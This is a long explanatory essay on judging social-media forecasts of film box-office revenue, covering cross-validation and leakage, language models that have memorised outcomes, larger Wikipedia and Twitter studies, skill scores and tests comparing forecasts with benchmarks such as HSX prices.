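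Bates and colleagues also found that cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to many samples of the same size, rather than the error of the particular model a researcher has. For ordinary least-squares regression with normally distributed errors of equal variance, they proved that the cross-validation estimate and the fitted model's true error are independent, given the predictor values. The true error depends on the model's coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, which are independent of the coefficients under these assumptions. If the 24 films happened to produce unusually bad coefficients, the cross-validation estimate would not tend to be any higher.

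A permutation test checks only whether the forecasts are better than chance. The researcher shuffles the revenues among the films, repeats the entire cross-validation, and does this perhaps 1,000 times. If only five of the shuffled data sets score as well as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test does not need bell-shaped data, which helps when *New Moon* is in the sample, but it doesn't measure how accurate the next forecast will be.

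### How noise can pass cross-validation

Leakage occurs when information about the test outcomes reaches the model before the test. One common form is easy to overlook because the cross-validation itself looks correct.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 columns of random numbers and the revenues of 24 films. The researcher calculates every column's correlation with revenue, keeps the strongest and runs leave-one-out testing on a regression with that one predictor. If the data are bell-shaped, the strongest correlation will be about 0.63, which leaves 60 per cent of the squared variation unexplained. Leaving each film out in turn raises this to about 72 per cent. It also raises the squared error from guessing the average to 109 per cent, because each film no longer contributes to the average used to forecast it. The result is

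predictive R² = 1 − 72/109 = 0.34

The researcher left each film out when estimating the coefficients, but had already used its revenue to choose the column of random numbers. As a result, the column appears to account for a third of the variation in films the model has not seen. On new films, its predictive R-squared would average about −0.4, because the forecasts would vary with an irrelevant number.

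Nested cross-validation prevents this by repeating the choice of predictors inside the test:

1. Set one film aside.
2. Using only the other 23, calculate the correlations for all 1,000 columns and choose the predictors.
3. If the method has a setting to tune, such as the strength of a lasso penalty, choose it by cross-validation within those 23 films.
4. Fit the chosen model to the 23 films and forecast the one set aside.
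5. Repeat the steps for every film, and calculate predictive R-squared from the 24 forecasts.

With random columns, the answer now averages about −0.4, as it should. The procedure may choose a different column in each round, which is itself a useful warning. To produce a final model, the researcher applies the same selection rules to all 24 films. The nested result estimates how well those rules work, rather than the accuracy of any one set of predictors. (Bates and colleagues use the name "nested cross-validation" for a different procedure, which estimates how wide the confidence interval should be and does not correct for choosing predictors beforehand.)

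When each of the 24 films is held out in turn, a computer can reapply a selection rule without using that film's revenue, but a researcher who has seen all the revenues can't remake their own choices without that knowledge. If someone chose a one-week window after noticing that it suited *Avatar*, that choice stays in every round, including the one that tests the model on *Avatar*.

Duplicate cases can cause leakage too. Retweets made up about 12 per cent of the tweets in the film study, and Asur and Huberman do not mention removing them before they cross-validated the sentiment classifier. If copies of the same tweet were in both the training and test data, the classifier could score well by matching text from its training data. Keeping all copies in the same fold would prevent this.

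### The case for in-sample tests

Some econometricians think researchers trust out-of-sample tests too much. Predictors that are significant in the full sample often fail on held-out data. Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, argued that the held-out test may have had too little data to detect a real relation. Many researchers instead conclude that the full-sample result was spurious.

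Asur and Huberman found a correlation of 0.50 between retweets and revenue across 24 films. If that is the true correlation, a test at the 5 per cent level has about a 70 per cent chance of detecting it with all 24 films, but only about a 25 per cent chance with eight held-out films, where the sample correlation must reach 0.71 to be significant.

Inoue and Kilian also rejected the idea that useless predictors pass in-sample tests more easily than held-out tests. Useless predictors raise R-squared, but the standard significance tests allow for the number of predictors in the model. Snooping invalidates both kinds of test. Once researchers see how a model performed on the held-out cases, they can change the predictors and try again, as Bollen and colleagues could when they compared eight sets of inputs on the same 15 trading days. Both kinds of test then need a stricter threshold that reflects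 the number of models tried.

To compare the tests, they calculated how often each would detect a real relation in large samples, with between 30 and 70 per cent of the data used for the first fit. A one-sided in-sample test, which looks for an effect in a direction specified beforehand, always detected the relation more often than the out-of-sample tests. This remained true when they added a useless second candidate predictor and corrected the thresholds for the search. For two-sided tests with the same correction, a rolling out-of-sample test sometimes did better.

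Inoue and Kilian's argument is convincing for testing whether a relation exists, provided the researchers either fixed the analysis in advance or can count the alternatives they tried. There is no serious doubt that tweets and film revenue are related, so holding out films to prove it would waste data. How accurate the forecasts will be is a different question. Inoue and Kilian say that choosing the better forecasting model is a separate problem, and that even a wrongly specified model may be the best choice.

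The difference matters most when a relation changes. Inoue and Kilian point out that an in-sample test can detect a predictor that worked for only part of the period, while an out-of-sample test may miss it. They count this in favour of the in-sample test, though they accept that out-of-sample tests suit some real-time forecasting problems. But a predictor that stopped working in December is useless to a studio deciding how much to spend next month, so rejecting it is correct. Inoue and Kilian's results describe very large samples, so they are only a rough guide to 24 films.

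Leave-one-out testing keeps most of the data available for fitting, since each fit uses 23 of the 24 films. But the researcher already has all 24 outcomes and can still let them influence the choice of model.

### Forecasts published before the outcome

The strongest test is for the researchers to fix the coefficients and then publish a dated forecast before the film opens. Nobody can adjust the keywords to suit a revenue figure that doesn't exist yet. The publication should include the details of a preregistered plan, the coefficients, the hour when the tweet count stops, and a forecast in dollars with a margin of error. If the researchers intend to refit the model after each weekend, they should also publish the rule for doing so.

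Researchers must also report every forecast. If they publish forecasts from ten models and later mention only the best, they are still data snooping, because they picked the model after seeing the outcomes. Naming one model in advance as the main one prevents this.

A few successful forecasts are weak evidence that a model predicts well. The table shows how precisely one can estimate a model's typical error from different numbers of forecasts, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed.

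| Published forecasts | 95% interval for the true typical error |
|---|---|
| 8 | 32% below to 92% above the observed error |
| 24 | 22% below to 39% above |
| 50 | 16% below to 24% above |
| 100 | 12% below to 16% above |

Fifty forecasts would give a studio a usable margin of error. About two films a week opened widely on a Friday during the winter of the Twitter study, so collecting 50 forecasts would take about six months. Film revenue is heavy-tailed, so the real margin would be wider, and even 50 films might include only a few hits.

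Showing that one method beats another can take longer. If the new method is closer to the truth on 75 per cent of films, about 30 films give an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. If it is closer on 60 per cent, the same chance requires about 190 films, or almost two years of releases.

Economic forecasting has the same difficulty. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) compared forecasts of American economic growth made at 150 monthly dates, but those dates covered only 50 quarters and so only 50 outcomes. The comparison could reliably detect only differences in typical error of at least 8.8 to 13.1 per cent, depending on the model. All the differences they found were smaller, and leaving out the year 2021 turned every apparent gain into a loss.

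### Language models that have memorised the outcome

Researchers now often use large language models to score posts or make forecasts directly, which creates another route for leakage. A model asked in 2026 to rate the enthusiasm of tweets about *Avatar* from December 2009 was probably trained on thousands of articles about the film's success, so its score may reflect that success as well as the tweets. Holding *Avatar* out of the regression doesn't remove it from the language model's training data.

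Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) measured this kind of memory for share prices in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They gave the model Llama 3.3 a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had risen or fallen that day, with "unknown" as a third option. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when a government loan sent the shares up sharply, the model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999 without seeing any news. For dates after its training data ended in December 2023, the average probability that it would give a direction rather than "unknown" fell almost to zero.

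Memory also appeared to improve the model's forecasts from news headlines. When recall was one standard deviation stronger, the link between the forecast and the next day's return was about a third stronger. Gao and colleagues found no such pattern after the training cutoff. However, they noted that little time has usually passed since a popular model's cutoff, which makes effects harder to detect.

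*ECP-Bench* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about films, games and music. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 72.9 per cent on items released before December 2023 to 55.0 per cent on items released from January 2026, after its training data ended. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 73.7 to 54.5 per cent. Memory of the older items, rather than harder new ones, probably explains much of the drop, because two small models that Kim and colleagues had trained for the task, using only older items, lost less than 5 points. The small models trailed the large ones on old items but led on new items.

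One of the tasks was to place a film's opening weekend in one of four bands, from under $5 million to over $75 million. GPT-5.5 chose the right band for 96 of 124 films from 2026, and the better of the two small models did so for 104. This suggests that language models can forecast, at least roughly, openings they could not have memorised. But the bands are wide, so a forecast in the right band can still miss by tens of millions of dollars.

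Telling a model to ignore what it has learned does not reliably work. In the film prompts of their test, Kim and colleagues told the models not to identify the real film, but accuracy across the whole benchmark still dropped sharply on new items. Removing titles and names helps, but a tweet about blue aliens on a moon called Pandora still identifies *Avatar*.

A researcher can check whether a model remembers an outcome by asking for it directly in a fresh session. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) describes such a check, in which the researchers asked the model whether and where each academic paper had been published. For a film, the researcher would ask how much it grossed on its opening weekend. A correct answer reveals a problem, but a wrong answer or "unknown" doesn't rule one out, since the model may vaguely associate the film with success without remembering the exact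 figure.

Correct guesses need to be compared with those of a model that had no access to the outcomes. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only the name of a quarter and asked whether the American economy had grown by more than 2 per cent. They measured how often a model rated a strong quarter above a weak one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Some models that could not have learned most of the outcomes still scored as high as 0.64, apparently because their answers happened to follow differences between periods. Six of seven modern models did clearly better than a comparison model with no access to the outcomes, which is much stronger evidence of memory than beating 0.5.

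It is safest to test a model only on films that opened after its training data ended. *Predicting Movie Hits Before They Happen with LLMs* (2025) left a gap of 6 to 12 months. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) went further by using 30 projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so the final totals did not exist when the researchers saved the pages. The model could not have memorised those totals, but an estimate from 30 cases is still imprecise. An observed correlation of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.85.

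Models that can search the web also need to be checked for access to information from after the forecast date. *OracleProto* (2026) describes a system that filters out search results containing such information, but in a sample of 10,000 results that passed the filter, 137 still revealed later facts. That is only 1.37 per cent, but a model may read dozens of results for one forecast, and a single article reporting a film's takings is enough to spoil the forecast.

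Researchers can study old films with a language model trained only on text from before the films' release. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a family of models with training cutoffs, but the earliest cutoff is in 2013, too late for the Twitter study. ChronoGPT, which Arunkumar and colleagues used, has a version for the end of every year from 1999 to 2024. The 2008 version could score tweets about all 24 films without having learned what any of them earned. It has only about 1.5 billion parameters, so it might score the tweets less accurately than a modern model. The researchers running the test would also still know the films' revenues.

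## What larger film samples showed

Mestyán and colleagues ran a regression like Asur and Huberman's on 13 times as many films, using activity on Wikipedia instead of tweets. They found Wikipedia pages for 312 of the 535 films that Box Office Mojo listed for American cinemas in 2010. For each film, they counted the page's views, editors and edits up to a given day before release. A fourth measure counted consecutive edits by the same person as one. The fifth predictor was the number of theatres showing the film on its opening weekend.

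With all five predictors, R-squared in ten-fold cross-validation reached 0.77 about a month before release, so the typical error was about 48 per cent of the error from guessing the average revenue. Page views alone predicted revenue about as well as the theatre count alone, and combining the two clearly improved on the theatre count alone.

The model used the actual theatre count from the opening weekend, so it was not quite a month-ahead forecast. A month earlier, a studio would have had only a planned or estimated count.

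### The same method on 24 films and on 312

Mestyán and colleagues also applied their method to the 24 films in the Twitter study. They fitted the model and tested it on the same films, as Asur and Huberman had done.

| Data source | Films | Time before release | Type of test | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 312 | about a month | ten-fold cross-validation | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia | 24 | a month | in-sample | above 0.925 |
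| Wikipedia | 24 | a few days | in-sample | 0.94 |
| Twitter | 24 | the night before | in-sample | 0.98 |

With Wikipedia data, moving from the 24 films to the 312 films lowers R-squared by more than 0.15, whereas replacing Twitter with Wikipedia on the 24 films lowers it by only 0.04. The Wikipedia comparison is the most direct evidence of how much a high R-squared can depend on the sample, because both rows use the same kind of data and the same form of model.

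The comparison does not isolate any one cause, however, because the type of test, the mix of films and the sample size all change together. The Stein formula gives a rough idea of how much each matters. If the 24-film model used all five predictors, its in-sample R-squared of 0.925 would fall to about 0.87 on new films, so the change of test explains about a third of the drop. The larger sample should have helped the 312-film model, since errors in its coefficients would lower its R-squared by less than 0.01. The remaining gap of about 0.10 probably comes mainly from the mix of films, although chance may also have raised the 24-film model's R-squared.

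The two samples contain very different films. The three hits that dominate the 24-film sample all opened in 2009, so they are not in the 312-film sample of 2010 releases, which includes many films with tiny openings.

The lower R-squared does not necessarily mean larger errors in dollars. The 24 openings have a standard deviation of $31.4 million, so a predictive R-squared of 0.87 corresponds to a typical error of about $11 million. The same error would give an R-squared of 0.77 for films whose openings had a standard deviation of $23.5 million.

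The Wikipedia model predicted hits more accurately than small films. It came close for *Iron Man 2*, *Toy Story 3*, *Inception* and *Shutter Island*, but did badly on *Never Let Me Go*, *Animal Kingdom* and *The Killer Inside Me*. Mestyán and colleagues attributed the difference to unpopular films having less Wikipedia activity. The logarithmic scales on their graph also contribute to it, because an error of $2 million that would hardly be visible for *Iron Man 2* puts a film that took in $100,000 far from the line.

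### Wikipedia forecasts in five countries

De Silva and Compton (2014), in *Prediction of Foreign Box Office Revenues Based on Wikipedia Page Activity*, repeated the analysis with newer American films and then in other countries. Their only predictors were page views and the number of screens, and they fitted a separate model for each country and each day before release. The table gives the highest R-squared they found in each country.

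| Country | Films | Highest R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 325 | 0.61 |
| Australia | 118 | 0.57 |
| Germany | 105 | 0.45 |
| United Kingdom | 141 | 0.34 |
| Japan | 95 | 0.30 |

These figures appear to be in-sample, but with two predictors and at least 95 films, overfitting could have raised them only slightly. In Japan, the typical error was still 84 per cent of the error from guessing the average, and the model often predicted twice what a film earned.

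De Silva and Compton suggested that the shared English-language Wikipedia might explain the poor British result. Page views don't show which country a reader is in, and more than 90 of the films in both the British and Australian lists had opened on a different date in the United States. In Britain, R-squared was highest 50 days before release and then declined, although it should have risen as people began looking up the film. But the Australian result was much better despite the same problem. The explanation also implies that the results for Germany and Japan, which have Wikipedias in their own languages, should have been good.

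The relation was fairly strong in one market but weak in others, even though de Silva and Compton re-estimated the coefficients for each country. Applying the American coefficients abroad would have been a harder test.

When de Silva and Compton removed the 100 highest-grossing American films, R-squared rose from 0.61 to almost 0.72. Small films were harder to forecast in proportion to their revenue, but R-squared depends on errors in dollars. Removing the hits greatly reduced both the dollar errors and the variation in revenue, and R-squared rose because the errors fell proportionally more. In the 24-film study, by contrast, the hits probably raised R-squared.

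### Google's claim of 94 per cent accuracy

In 2013 Google announced that it could predict opening-weekend revenue four weeks ahead "with 94% accuracy". Its model used searches for a film's trailer, whether the film belonged to a franchise, and the season of its release. The sample was 99 of the top box-office hits of 2012.

The announcement did not define accuracy, but the 94 per cent figure was probably an R-squared. According to Celluloid Junkie's *Dissecting Google's Box Office Prediction Study* (2013), Google's full paper attributed 70 per cent of the variation in revenue to search volume. A model that also used ad clicks, theatre count and franchise status had an "accuracy" of 92 per cent the day before release. The increase from 70 to 92 per cent looks like R-squared rising as Google added predictors. De Silva and Compton also took the 94 per cent to be the share of variation explained.

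If so, the figure does not mean that forecasts came within 6 per cent of the actual openings, just as the Twitter model's 97 per cent did not mean that its forecasts came within 3 per cent. If the openings had a standard deviation of $30 million, the typical error would be about $7 million, even for films that took only $10 million.

Overfitting is a minor concern with 99 films and about three predictors, since the Stein formula would lower an R-squared of 0.94 only to about 0.935. The choice of films matters more, because nobody knows four weeks before release which films will be among the year's top hits. A model fitted only to hits tends to forecast too high for a film that flops, and testing it on the same hits can't reveal this.

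Google also found that searches four weeks before release predicted revenue better than searches closer to release. If its analysts compared several weeks and chose the best, some of the advantage may be due to chance. They would need to test the four-week rule on films from another year.

Google sells search advertising, and its announcement encouraged studios to buy more. The company estimated that a film with 20,000 more paid clicks than a similar film would take up to $7.5 million more on its opening weekend. That is up to $375 per click, far more than a cinema ticket costs. People already interested in a film are more likely to click on its advertisements, so clicks can help predict revenue without causing much of it.

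### The supposed refutation of the Twitter study

In a footnote to their critique of the Twitter-mood paper, Lachanski and Pav wrote that a later study had "discredited" the use of Twitter to predict film revenue. They meant *Why Watching Movie Tweets Won’t Tell the Whole Story?* (Wong, Sen and Chiang, 2012). They gave no analysis to support the remark and cited the original authors as "Huberman and Sitar".

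Wong and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether Twitter users' opinions of films matched those on the review sites IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes. They tracked 34 films in February and March 2012, some newly released and others nominated for Academy Awards. Classifiers trained on 10,975 hand-labelled tweets sorted the rest by relevance, sentiment, and whether the writer had already seen the film.

To study revenue, they calculated a "hype-approval factor", the number of positive tweets from people who had not yet seen a film divided by the number from people who had. They then grouped films by whether this factor exceeded 1, whether the film's IMDb score was at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether it had earned $50 million. Their diagram of the results contains only 16 of the 34 films.

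| Hype-approval factor | IMDb score | Earned $50 million or more | Earned less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 0.7 or more | 2 | 0 |
| Above 1 | Below 0.7 | 1 | 3 |
| Below 1 | 0.7 or more | 2 | 4 |
| Below 1 | Below 0.7 | 1 | 3 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that a high value on both measures could indicate financial success, but that other combinations were poor predictors. The favourable result rests on two films, *The Woman in Black* and *Safe House*. Six of the 16 films earned $50 million, so two films picked at random would both have earned that much one time in eight.

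None of this tests Asur and Huberman's model. Wong and colleagues did not regress opening-weekend revenue on tweet-rate, and the tweets they used for this comparison came from the week after release. Their ratio also leaves out the number of tweets, which the Twitter model relied on. A film with 100,000 positive tweets from people planning to see it and 100,000 from people who had seen it has the same ratio as a film with 100 of each. The number of tweets could therefore predict revenue well even if the ratio predicts it badly.

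The $50 million threshold counts a film that earned $49 million as a failure. Wong and colleagues also collected all the revenue figures on 12 March, when some films had been in cinemas much longer than others. They reported that their main observations held for any threshold between $20 million and $60 million, which addresses the choice of threshold but not the films' unequal time in cinemas.

Their paper does raise two doubts about the quality of the Twitter data. Even after they had filtered the tweets for film titles, their classifier judged 51 per cent to be irrelevant or not in English. A tweet saying "thanks for the help", for instance, matches the title of *The Help*. They also pointed out that Asur and Huberman had tested sentiment classification on easy cases, using films with distinctive titles and tweets that three people had labelled identically. Their own sentiment classifier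 was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with the 98 per cent that Asur and Huberman reported. These are good reasons to doubt that the method would work as well for every film, but they do not discredit the original result.

### What Twitter adds to ordinary film data

A better test of Twitter's value is whether it improves forecasts that already use a film's budget, genre and number of screens. In *Box Office Buzz*, Lehrer and Xie (2016) ran this test on films released in North America between October 2010 and June 2013 with budgets of $20 million to $100 million. The percentages in their summary table imply a sample of 94 films. They measured the number of tweets about each film and their average sentiment in five periods covering the four weeks before release.

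The researchers randomly held out between 10 and 40 films, fitted their models to the rest and forecast the held-out films' opening-weekend revenue. They repeated this 10,001 times for each test-group size. The ten methods that used Twitter data all forecast better than the one that did not.

Most of those comparisons change the statistical method as well as the data. The clearest one compares two ordinary least-squares regressions, one with 18 predictors describing the film and the other with the same 18 plus ten from Twitter. The table shows how much the Twitter predictors reduced the median error across the repeated tests.

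| Films held out | Films used in each fit | Reduction in mean squared error | Reduction in mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84 | 46% | 28% |
| 20 | 74 | 42% | 27% |
| 30 | 64 | 35% | 23% |
| 40 | 54 | 24% | 13% |

These gains are substantial, and they were measured on films not used to estimate the coefficients. The sample also excluded films that cost more than $100 million, so the gains do not depend on the most expensive blockbusters. But they shrink when fewer films are available for fitting, because the larger model has more coefficients to estimate.

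The same problem is much worse in Lehrer and Xie's forecasts of DVD and Blu-ray sales, which covered 79 films and used 38 predictors once the Twitter data were included. Adding the Twitter data increased the squared error by 38 per cent when they fitted the regressions to 69 films, and made it almost seven times as large when they used 54. Methods that combined many smaller models avoided this and forecast sales much better than the regression without Twitter. The Twitter data were informative, but least squares could not reliably estimate so many coefficients from so few films.

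In-sample fit does not show most of this loss. In the *Online Appendix for “Box Office Buzz”* (2016), Lehrer and Xie report an R-squared of 0.816 for the 28-predictor regression on opening revenue. With 94 films, the Stein formula reduces it to 0.62.

In the appendix, Lehrer and Xie also added the number of tweets and the tweets' sentiment separately to a model that included the film's characteristics. R-squared was 0.81 with the number of tweets and 0.43 with sentiment. This supports Asur and Huberman's decision to base their opening-weekend model on the number of tweets.

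Lehrer and Xie nevertheless concluded that sentiment improved forecasts of new cases more than the number of tweets did. The table behind that conclusion seems to have two column headings swapped. As printed, the squared error is 2.1 times that of the full model when only the number of tweets is used, and 1.1 times when only sentiment is used. But their other results for opening revenue imply a ratio of about 2.2 for sentiment alone. If the headings are reversed, the number of tweets matters more in the forecasts, as it does in the in-sample results.

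The tests may exaggerate the gains because Lehrer and Xie appear to have used the full sample to narrow millions of possible models down to 95 before holding out any films for testing. If so, information about the test films leaked into the methods that averaged those models, though not into the two regressions compared in the table.

The other feature, which affects every comparison, is that the number of screens was the studio's forecast from six weeks before release, while the Twitter data ran up to the day before. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having newer information, whatever its source. By the eve of release a studio knows how many screens it has actually booked, and Lehrer and Xie's figures don't show how much tweets would add to a forecast that used that number.

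*The Bigger Picture*, a follow-up by Lehrer and Xie (2018), removed the budget limits and studied 178 films. The linear regression without Twitter data again gave the worst forecasts. Three machine-learning methods ranked the number of tweets in the three days before release as the first or second most important predictor of opening revenue. The films were due to open on about 2,900 screens on average, so the sample can't have included many of the very small releases that Mestyán and colleagues' model had forecast badly.

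The follow-up also suggests that a single straight line poorly describes how tweets relate to revenue. Methods that split the films into groups, letting the relation differ between groups, were on average 30 to 40 per cent more accurate than conventional regressions. For the most expensive quarter of films, the number of tweets four to six days before release came first in all three rankings, but for the second-cheapest quarter, the number of tweets did not come first in any of them. Each quarter contains only about 45 films, though, so the exact rankings could easily change with another sample.

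Studies that sort films into revenue bands are harder to compare with these results. Mestyán and colleagues cite a neural network by Sharda and Delen that used pre-release information to place films in nine classes, from flop to blockbuster. It classified 36.9 per cent of test films correctly and placed 75.2 per cent within one class of the correct one. The better of Kim and colleagues' small language models classified 84 per cent of new films correctly, but it used only four bands, so the higher score does not by itself show that it was the better forecaster.

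## Comparing a forecast with a benchmark

The accuracy of a forecast means little unless we know how well a simpler method would have done on the same cases. *What Can Search Predict?* (Goel, 2009) gives the example of forecasting whether a day will be cloudy in Cold Bay, Alaska. Cold Bay has only ten sunny days a year, so someone who predicts cloud every day is right on 355 days out of 365, or 97 per cent. A forecast that is 97 per cent accurate there may sound impressive, but it is no more accurate than predicting cloud every day.

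A skill score measures how far a method improves on such a benchmark:

skill = 1 − (error of the new method) / (error of the benchmark)

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, a forecast no better than the benchmark scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. In Cold Bay, a forecaster who is wrong on 11 days a year is 97 per cent accurate but has a skill score of 1 − 11/10, or −0.1. One who is wrong on five days is only slightly more accurate, at 98.6 per cent, but has a skill score of 0.5.

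Predictive R-squared is a skill score that compares a forecast's squared errors with those from predicting the average every time. That benchmark is easy to beat, since no studio expected *New Moon* to open like an average film. HSX is much harder to beat, so Asur and Huberman's claim to have done so is the more interesting part of their result.

### Is 0.973 better than 0.965?

The tweet model left 2.7% of the variance in revenue unexplained, and the HSX model left 3.5%. The tweet model's skill against the HSX model is therefore 1 − 0.027/0.035, or 0.23, which looks more substantial than a gap of 0.8 percentage points. The typical residual is about $5.2 million for the tweet model and $5.9 million for the HSX model.

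The HSX model's unexplained variance is 1.3 times as large as the tweet model's. If Asur and Huberman had fitted the two models to separate samples of films, statisticians would compare this ratio with the F distribution, which describes how much the ratio of two estimated variances varies by chance when the true variances are equal. The distribution depends on each model's degrees of freedom, which are the number of films minus the number of coefficients. The tweet model has 24 − 9 = 15 degrees of freedom. Asur and Huberman do not state how many predictors the HSX model had, but its p-value fits eight better than seven or nine, so 15 is a reasonable guess for that model too.

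With 15 degrees of freedom for each model, the ratio would have to exceed about 2.4 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, even if the researcher had predicted in advance which model would do better. If the models were equally good, a ratio of 1.3 or more in favour of the tweet model would occur about three times in ten. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true ratio runs from 0.45 to 3.7, so either model could be much better than the other.

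This is only a rough guide, because both models describe the same films. If a snowstorm kept audiences at home, both models would probably have been too high for that weekend's films, and that shared error doesn't help show which model is better. A proper test removes the shared error by comparing the two models' errors film by film. Under the Pitman-Morgan test, a standard paired test of two variances, a ratio of 1.3 across 24 films would be significant only if the two models' errors had a correlation of about 0.96 or more. Asur and Huberman published no film-by-film errors, so readers can't calculate that correlation or run the test.

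### The Diebold-Mariano test

The usual paired test for forecasts is one that the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. For each film, the researcher calculates the difference between the two squared errors:

d = (HSX error)² − (tweet error)²

A positive d means the tweet model came closer to the actual value. The test statistic is the average of d divided by its standard error. If the two methods are equally accurate, the statistic should be near zero. In large samples, a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5 per cent level. Researchers can replace squared error with another measure of loss, such as absolute or percentage error. When forecasts are made several periods ahead, neighbouring errors tend to be correlated, and the standard error has to account for that.

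In small samples the test finds too many differences. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold published a correction in 1997, which multiplies the statistic by

√((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n)

where n is the number of forecasts and h is the number of periods ahead. It also replaces the normal distribution with Student's t with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For 24 forecasts made one period ahead, the multiplier is 0.98 and the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.07. With h = 1, the corrected test is the same as an ordinary paired t-test on the values of d.

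The test works poorly when one film dominates the sample. If the two models did equally well on every film except *New Moon*, d would be zero for 23 films and large for one. The corrected statistic would then be exactly 1, however large the error on that film, because it raises the average and the standard error in the same proportion. A single film therefore can't make the difference significant on its own.

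A sign test avoids the problem by counting the films on which each model came closer. One model would have to be closer on at least 18 of the 24 films for the result to be significant. But the test ignores the size of the errors, which matters to a studio.

Either test should use forecasts of films that the researchers left out of the fitting, not in-sample residuals.

### The market as a forecaster

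An HSX price is a forecast made before release, but Asur and Huberman refitted a series of these prices to the 24 revenues. Some conversion was necessary because HSX at first ties a film's stock to its opening weekend but later values it by its takings over four weeks, as Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) explain in *Prediction Without Markets*. They therefore used the price on the day before release as a single predictor of opening revenue. This method needs only two coefficients, which a forecaster could estimate from earlier films.

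The number of coefficients affects the comparison. By the Stein formula, errors in the estimated coefficients add about 64 per cent to the squared error of an eight-predictor model fitted to 24 films, but only 9 per cent to that of a one-predictor model. If a model using a single HSX price had an adjusted R-squared of 0.960, its expected predictive R-squared on new films would therefore be 0.956, the same as the tweet model's, even though it would look clearly worse in the paper's table.

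The table of opening-weekend models also omits an obvious benchmark, the theatre count alone. It shows how much the theatre count adds to the tweets, but not the reverse. The correlation of 39 per cent that Asur gave Techdirt would imply an R-squared of only 0.15 for the theatre count in this sample, which favours the tweets. But in Mestyán and colleagues' larger sample, the theatre count did about as well as Wikipedia page views.

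None of the six second-weekend regressions uses the film's first-weekend takings, which a studio would already know. The regressions covering every film showing on a given weekend also omit the previous weekend's takings, a natural starting point for a forecast, though some of those films were two months old. Adjusted R-squared values of 0.92 to 0.97 are hard to judge without comparing them with a forecast based on those earlier takings.

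### How much better HSX is than a simple model

HSX was a demanding benchmark, but a simple model can come close to it. Goel, Reeves and colleagues compared three forecasts of opening-weekend revenue for 97 films released between September 2008 and September 2009. The first was the converted HSX price. The second was a regression on the number of screens and the number of Yahoo searches for the film in the week before it opened. They forecast each film with a regression fitted to the other 96. The third was the average for recent films, $8.1 million. They measured errors in natural logarithms, so the table also gives each typical error as a multiple. The skill scores use squared errors.

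| Forecast | Typical error (logarithms) | As a multiple | Skill against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSX price | 0.65 | 1.9 | 0.88 |
| Screens and searches | 0.69 | 2.0 | 0.87 |
| Average film | 1.90 | 6.7 | 0 |

HSX's typical error was only 6 per cent smaller than that of a model with two predictors. Its skill was 0.11 against that model and 0.88 against the average film. The 6 per cent difference may be partly due to chance, since 97 films are too few to detect such a small difference reliably.

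The multiples are a useful check on the high skill scores. When the HSX price implied an opening of $10 million, a typical error would put the actual figure at about $5 million or $19 million. Goel and colleagues read 0.65 as an error of roughly 65 per cent, but that approximation works only for small errors. The market could be wrong by a factor of nearly two and still have a skill of 0.88, because openings range from hundreds of thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions.

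Across some 7,000 American football games, the Las Vegas betting market typically missed the final points difference by 13.3 points, while a forecast that used only the average home advantage missed by 14.5. The market's skill against this benchmark is 0.16. A model with three parameters, based on home advantage and the two teams' recent results, was only 3 per cent less accurate than the market. The same kind of market scores 0.88 for films because films, unlike football teams, are not closely matched.

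If tweets predict openings about as well as HSX does, they may be no better than a count of screens and searches. This is tentative because the two studies used different films and error scales, but Asur and Huberman's comparison with HSX doesn't rule it out.

### Search volume against public data

Goel and four Yahoo colleagues also published a broader test of online attention in 2010. They used search volume to forecast, days or weeks ahead, the opening-weekend revenue of 119 films, the first-month sales of 106 video games and the chart positions of 307 songs. Search volume alone predicted the outcome in all three fields, but models built from publicly available data often did better. Adding search volume to those models generally improved their forecasts modestly.

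They found the same with influenza. In 2009, teams from Yahoo and Google had shown that searches for flu-related terms closely followed the flu levels that the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the American public health agency, later reported. The correlation was around 0.95. Goel (2009), in *The Future is Yesterday*, compared the searches with an autoregressive model, which forecasts a quantity from its own recent values:

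flu this week = β₀ + β₁ × (flu last week) + β₂ × (flu the week before)

The CDC takes one or two weeks to publish its figures, while search data is available immediately. On 22 March, someone with access to search records could estimate flu levels for the week of 15 to 21 March. By that day or a few days later, the CDC would have published its figures for the two weeks before that one. Those two figures predicted the level for 15 to 21 March slightly better than searches from the week itself. A model that used both was slightly more accurate still.

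Flu rises and falls gradually, so last week's level is a good predictor of this week's. This makes a correlation of 0.95 less impressive than it would be for something that changes abruptly. Nobody seems to have compared the search-based predictions with this simple benchmark earlier, and Goel suggests this is because the predictions looked so good on their own.

### The last election as a benchmark

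Gayo-Avello proposed two benchmarks for election forecasts in the 2012 review of Twitter studies, all of which had appeared after the votes they covered. The benchmark for winners is to predict that the incumbent will win, which happens in about nine out of ten American races. The benchmark for vote shares is to predict that every party will get the same share as in the previous election.

The review counted about half of 14 attempts to predict an election from Twitter as successes. Six of the seven successes came from the six American races of 2010 in which Metaxas and colleagues tried two methods each, so the attempts cover far fewer than 14 independent elections. A success rate of one half is also poor when the incumbent usually wins. A sitting senator ran in three of those six races (Colorado, Nevada and California) and won each time, so predicting an incumbent win would have been right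 in all three. Tweet counts were right in two of them and sentiment in one.

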